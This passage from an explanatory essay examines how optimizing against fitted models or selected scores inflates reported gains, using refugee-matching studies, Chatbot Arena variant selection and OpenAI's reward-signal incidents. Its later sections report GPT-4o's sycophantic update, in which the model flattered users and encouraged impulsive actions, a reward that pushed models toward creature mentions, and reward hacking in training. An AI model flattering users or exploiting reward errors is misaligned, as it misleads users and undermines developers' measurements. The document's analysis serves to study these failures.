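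Of those 55 papers, 53 calculated the improvement from a fitted outcome model, which predicts what would have happened under decisions that nobody made. Of these, 35 had used the same model to choose the policy. The figure they published is therefore the chosen policy's score under that model, V̂(π̂), and the optimizer's curse applies directly. As justification, 25 of the 53 papers cited the model's accuracy, 19 its stability across samples and 7 its calibration. Nine gave a confidence interval for the improvement, but none accounted for the optimization.

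The survey shows how common the method is, but Bastani and colleagues didn't re-evaluate any of the 53 policies, so it doesn't show how wrong the results are. Some of the claimed improvements may be accurate. The survey also covers only one journal, and the screening favored papers whose abstracts claimed a gain.

### Refugee matching when no match can help

To see how large the error could be, Bastani and colleagues simulated a problem in which the true improvement is zero. US resettlement agencies assign refugees to cities with limited places. Two earlier studies had fitted models to past placements, used them to choose new assignments, and estimated from the models that employment would rise by between 22% and 75%. In the simulation, a refugee with characteristics x who is placed in city t finds work with probability

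½·f_X(x) + ½·f_L(t).

Some refugees are more employable and some cities have more jobs, but no refugee benefits more than another from a particular city. Suppose two refugees have f_X values of 0.6 and 0.2, and two cities with one place each have f_L values of 0.5 and 0.1. The expected number of jobs is 0.7 either way the refugees are assigned. When every city is full, all assignments give the same expected number of jobs.

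The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees randomly placed among 43 cities, then optimized the placement of 1,000 more. They repeated the optimization for 250 groups of new arrivals. With gradient-boosted trees, which one of the original studies used, the model-based estimate was a false gain of about 60%. LASSO regression and "honest" random forests gave smaller false gains.

The other original study had checked its result with models trained on resampled data. In the simulation, this check left the LASSO's false gain at least as large as before. The check reduced the false gain for boosted trees and removed most of it for the forests, but the forests had sizeable errors in other versions of the simulation.

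Importance weighting gave unbiased but very noisy estimates. If each city receives as many refugees as before, the variance of the self-normalized estimate is about 42/1,000 of the variance of a single refugee's outcome. With 34% of refugees employed, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so an improvement of nearly a third in the employment rate would be no larger than the standard error.

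The simulation shows that the method can produce a reported gain of 60% when there is no real gain, so a reported gain of that size is weak evidence of a real one. Bastani and colleagues say the simulation doesn't show that the policies in the original studies are ineffective.

### A linear model that fits well and chooses badly

A small example shows how an accurate model can produce such an error. A treatment t can take any value from 0 to 1. The outcome rises in a straight line from 0 at t = 0 to y_max at t = t₀, then falls in a straight line to 0 at t = 1. With t₀ = 0.99 and y_max = 1, the outcome is t/0.99 up to 0.99 and 100(1 − t) after that. The analyst has unlimited, noiseless data with treatments spread evenly at random, and fits a line through the origin. The least-squares slope is

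E[t·outcome]/E[t²] = ((1 + t₀)/6)/(1/3) = (1 + t₀)/2 = 0.995.

The line always rises, so the optimizer picks t = 1. The model predicts an outcome of 0.995, but the true outcome is 0. The best treatment, t = 0.99, has an outcome of 1, so the regret is 1.

By the usual measures, this model is excellent. With ε = 1 − t₀, its mean squared error is ε(4 − ε)/12, or about 0.0033, and it explains 96% of the variation in outcomes. The average error is small because only 1% of the historical treatments lie in the region where the line is badly wrong. For policies that favor this region, the change-of-measure inequality from the theorems on reward models gives only a weak guarantee. A policy that picks treatments evenly from the top 1% has a coverage coefficient of 100, so the inequality allows an overestimate of up to √(0.0033 × 100), or 0.58, and the actual overestimate is 0.49. For a policy that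 always picks t = 1, the coefficient is infinite and the inequality gives no limit.

A calibration check would probably miss the problem too. If the analyst divides the treatments into ten equal groups, the top group has an average prediction of 0.945 and an average outcome of 0.909. With 100 groups, the top one has an average prediction of 0.990 and an average outcome of 0.5, but few analysts have enough data for such narrow groups.

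The treatments here were assigned at random, which rules out hidden reasons why some people received a particular one. The error comes from fitting a straight line to a curve.

Sample splitting means choosing the policy with one model and evaluating it with another, trained on separate data. This guards against random error but not systematic error. Models trained on two halves of an unlimited dataset have the same slope, so the second model also predicts 0.995 at t = 1. A held-out test with importance weights would work better because it uses the actual outcomes of treatments near 1.

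### When regularization creates the gain

A more flexible model could follow the bend, but such models need regularization, a penalty that keeps them from fitting noise. Bastani and colleagues' second example shows that the penalty can also create a false gain, even when the model family contains the true function.

Suppose there are two cities, A and B, and each refugee has a single characteristic x, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The average outcome is b·x in either city, with b > 0, so placement makes no difference. The analyst's model has one coefficient for x and another for an extra effect of x in city B. Their true values are b and 0. Nearly all past refugees went to B, where predictions depend only on the sum of the two coefficients, so the data barely constrain how b is divided between them. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients. Dividing b equally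 halves this penalty compared with the true values and hardly changes the fit, so the fitted model predicts about b·x in B and b·x/2 in A.

The optimizer therefore sends everyone with a negative x to A, where the predicted outcome is less negative. The model's average prediction for this policy is b/(2√(2π)), or about 0.20b, while the true average is 0. If b = 1 and 1% of past refugees went to A, dividing b exactly equally adds only 0.0025 to the mean squared error. A second model trained on separate data would divide b in the same way and appear to confirm the gain.

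Bastani and colleagues prove that the prediction error and the disagreement between separately trained models can both go to zero as the data grow, while the false gain stays above a fixed amount. In their proof, city A's share of refugees shrinks as the sample grows. If that share stayed fixed and the penalty faded, the false gain would eventually disappear.

Regularization can also make a real gain look smaller. Suppose x matters only in city B, so the average outcome is b·x there and 0 in A. Since nearly all the data come from B, ridge regression produces almost the same model as before and predicts the same gain of 0.20b. But the true gain from sending everyone with a negative x to A is now about 0.40b. The fitted model therefore can't be used to tell whether the true gain is zero or twice the prediction.

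### The refugee data re-examined

Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), several of whom co-wrote one of the original studies, replied in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. The reply re-evaluates that study's assignments with importance weighting and with a combined method, augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW). A central question is whether regularization exaggerated or reduced the gain. AIPW starts from the model's predictions, then adds a weighted average of the model's errors on refugees whose actual city matched the proposed one. If the assignment probabilities are correct, this removes the model's bias.

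The table shows estimated gains in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. About 34% of the refugees found work under the actual assignments.

| Assignments | Model-based | Importance weighting | AIPW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| Original models, small cities pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| Newer models, 2016 arrivals | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |

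Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original results. The central estimates support this conclusion, since the model-based figure isn't consistently the highest. But the intervals are wide. In the first row, the importance-weighted interval includes zero and extends to more than twice the model-based gain. Pooling the small cities gives intervals that exclude zero, but it evaluates a slightly different procedure, which places refugees at random within the pooled group. The three rows also cover overlapping groups of arrivals, so they aren't independent evidence.

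Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularization made their models underpredict how much particular refugees gain from particular cities, much as in the second version of the ridge example. The newer models also use Bayesian averages, which avoid the curse if the prior is right. Both explanations are plausible, but the reply tests neither separately. Bastani and colleagues attribute the large false gain that boosted trees produced in their simulation to instability, so the two groups may have used trees with different amounts of regularization.

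In a revised version of their paper, Bastani and colleagues credit the reply with using model-free estimates to establish the gains but still advise against model-based evaluation. The two positions are compatible because a method that often reports false gains can also be used to evaluate a policy that works.

### Publishing the best of many variants

Selection can also inflate scores that come directly from human votes. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, enter a prompt and vote between responses from two unnamed language models. LMArena, which runs the site, fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many unreleased variants at once and could choose to publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4.

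The highest of the 27 scores is likely to be too high because of the optimizer's curse. On the Arena's scale, a model that leads another by 400 points is expected to win ten times as often as it loses. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points. If all 27 variants were equally good, the best score would therefore be about 13 points too high on average.

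The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report two simulated gains that are hard to reconcile, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated spread between variants was arbitrary, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation above gives about 14 points for 50 equally good variants, so LMArena's figure is reasonable for the overestimate alone. Both sides have an interest in the result, and many of the study's authors work at Cohere, which develops competing models.

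Much of a larger gain could be real. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest-scoring of 27 variants leads the average one by about 42 points. Of these, 38 reflect a real difference in how often voters prefer it, and 4 are overestimate. LMArena argues that testing benefits developers by helping them find their best model. But a developer who can test only one variant cannot select among several, so the ranking partly reflects how many variants each company tried.

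Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap. But with intervals of about 21 points on either side, the higher-scoring of two identical copies is overrated by about 6 points on average.

LMArena says the bias quickly disappears as new votes come in, and it planned to mark some scores as provisional until a model had received 2,000 votes after its release. But if the earlier votes still count, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones reduces a 14-point bias only to about 9 points. Excluding the votes used to choose the variant would remove the bias immediately. The programmer Simon Willison criticized LMArena's first public response for not addressing selection.

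Singh and colleagues observed the private testing but didn't have the private variants' scores, so no one can calculate from their data how much selection inflated Llama 4's ranking. Other practices, such as training on Arena data, could also have raised scores. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from 0 to 70%. Its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, but improved little on other tasks. LMArena points out that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result may not apply to human votes.

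Llama 4's results on other benchmarks involved a different kind of selection. According to The Decoder, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If one model scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in conversation, and another scores 60 and 80, a developer could publish 80 for both. Each score would be accurate for one of the models, even though neither model scored 80 in both.

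### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

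Changing the weights can reverse the choice even if each signal stays the same. Suppose the main signal gives a candid response 0.6 and a flattering one 0.3, while the ratings signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. With 80% of the weight on the main signal, the candid response scores 0.58 and the flattering one 0.42. With equal weights, the flattering response scores higher, at 0.60 to 0.55.

OpenAI's account doesn't establish whether the flattery came from a search exploiting errors in a learned evaluator. Users can't rate every response generated in training, so a model presumably predicted their ratings, but OpenAI doesn't describe that model or report its accuracy. The predictions may have been correct, since OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favor agreeable responses. In that case, a uniform guarantee about predicting ratings would not have prevented the flattery.

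The tests before release support the same conclusion. OpenAI gave the finished model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The model was fixed before this test, so a per-policy guarantee applied to the result, at least for similar users over a similar period. But users' approval differed from what OpenAI wanted to measure. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's other evaluations also looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user results.

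The update also changed how the model used memory and added newer training data, which are other possible causes. OpenAI says each of the update's changes had looked beneficial by itself, but that their combination may have caused the problem. It describes this as an early assessment and gives no results from retraining the model without the ratings signal, so the contribution of each change is unknown.

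### Goblins and a reward for playfulness

A later case, described in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), has more direct evidence about the reward. The company investigated why its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures more often. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for the model, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, a rate per response nearly 80 times as high as in all other responses.

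OpenAI then compared training responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. This is good evidence that training favored the words, but those responses may also have been more playful in other ways, which the reward was supposed to encourage. OpenAI later removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so any later decline in the words' use wouldn't show which change mattered more.

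OpenAI attributes the preference for creatures to a "reward signal" but doesn't say whether that signal was a learned model. The preference was also common across ordinary training responses, so it was a systematic error that checking average scores could have found, unlike a rare error that appears only after a long search.

The habit also spread to responses where the reward had never been used. Creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy setting as with it. OpenAI says the model generalized what it had learned, and that reusing its responses as training data can reinforce such habits. Even a reward that was accurate for every possible Nerdy response would not guarantee anything about how training on those responses changes the model's other answers.

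These cases are narrower than what developers usually call reward hacking, which includes exploiting mistakes in programmed tests as well as in learned scores. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance, and that it was repairing or removing training environments that encourage misaligned behavior. This is evidence of a continuing problem with training incentives, but not that a learned grader is the cause.
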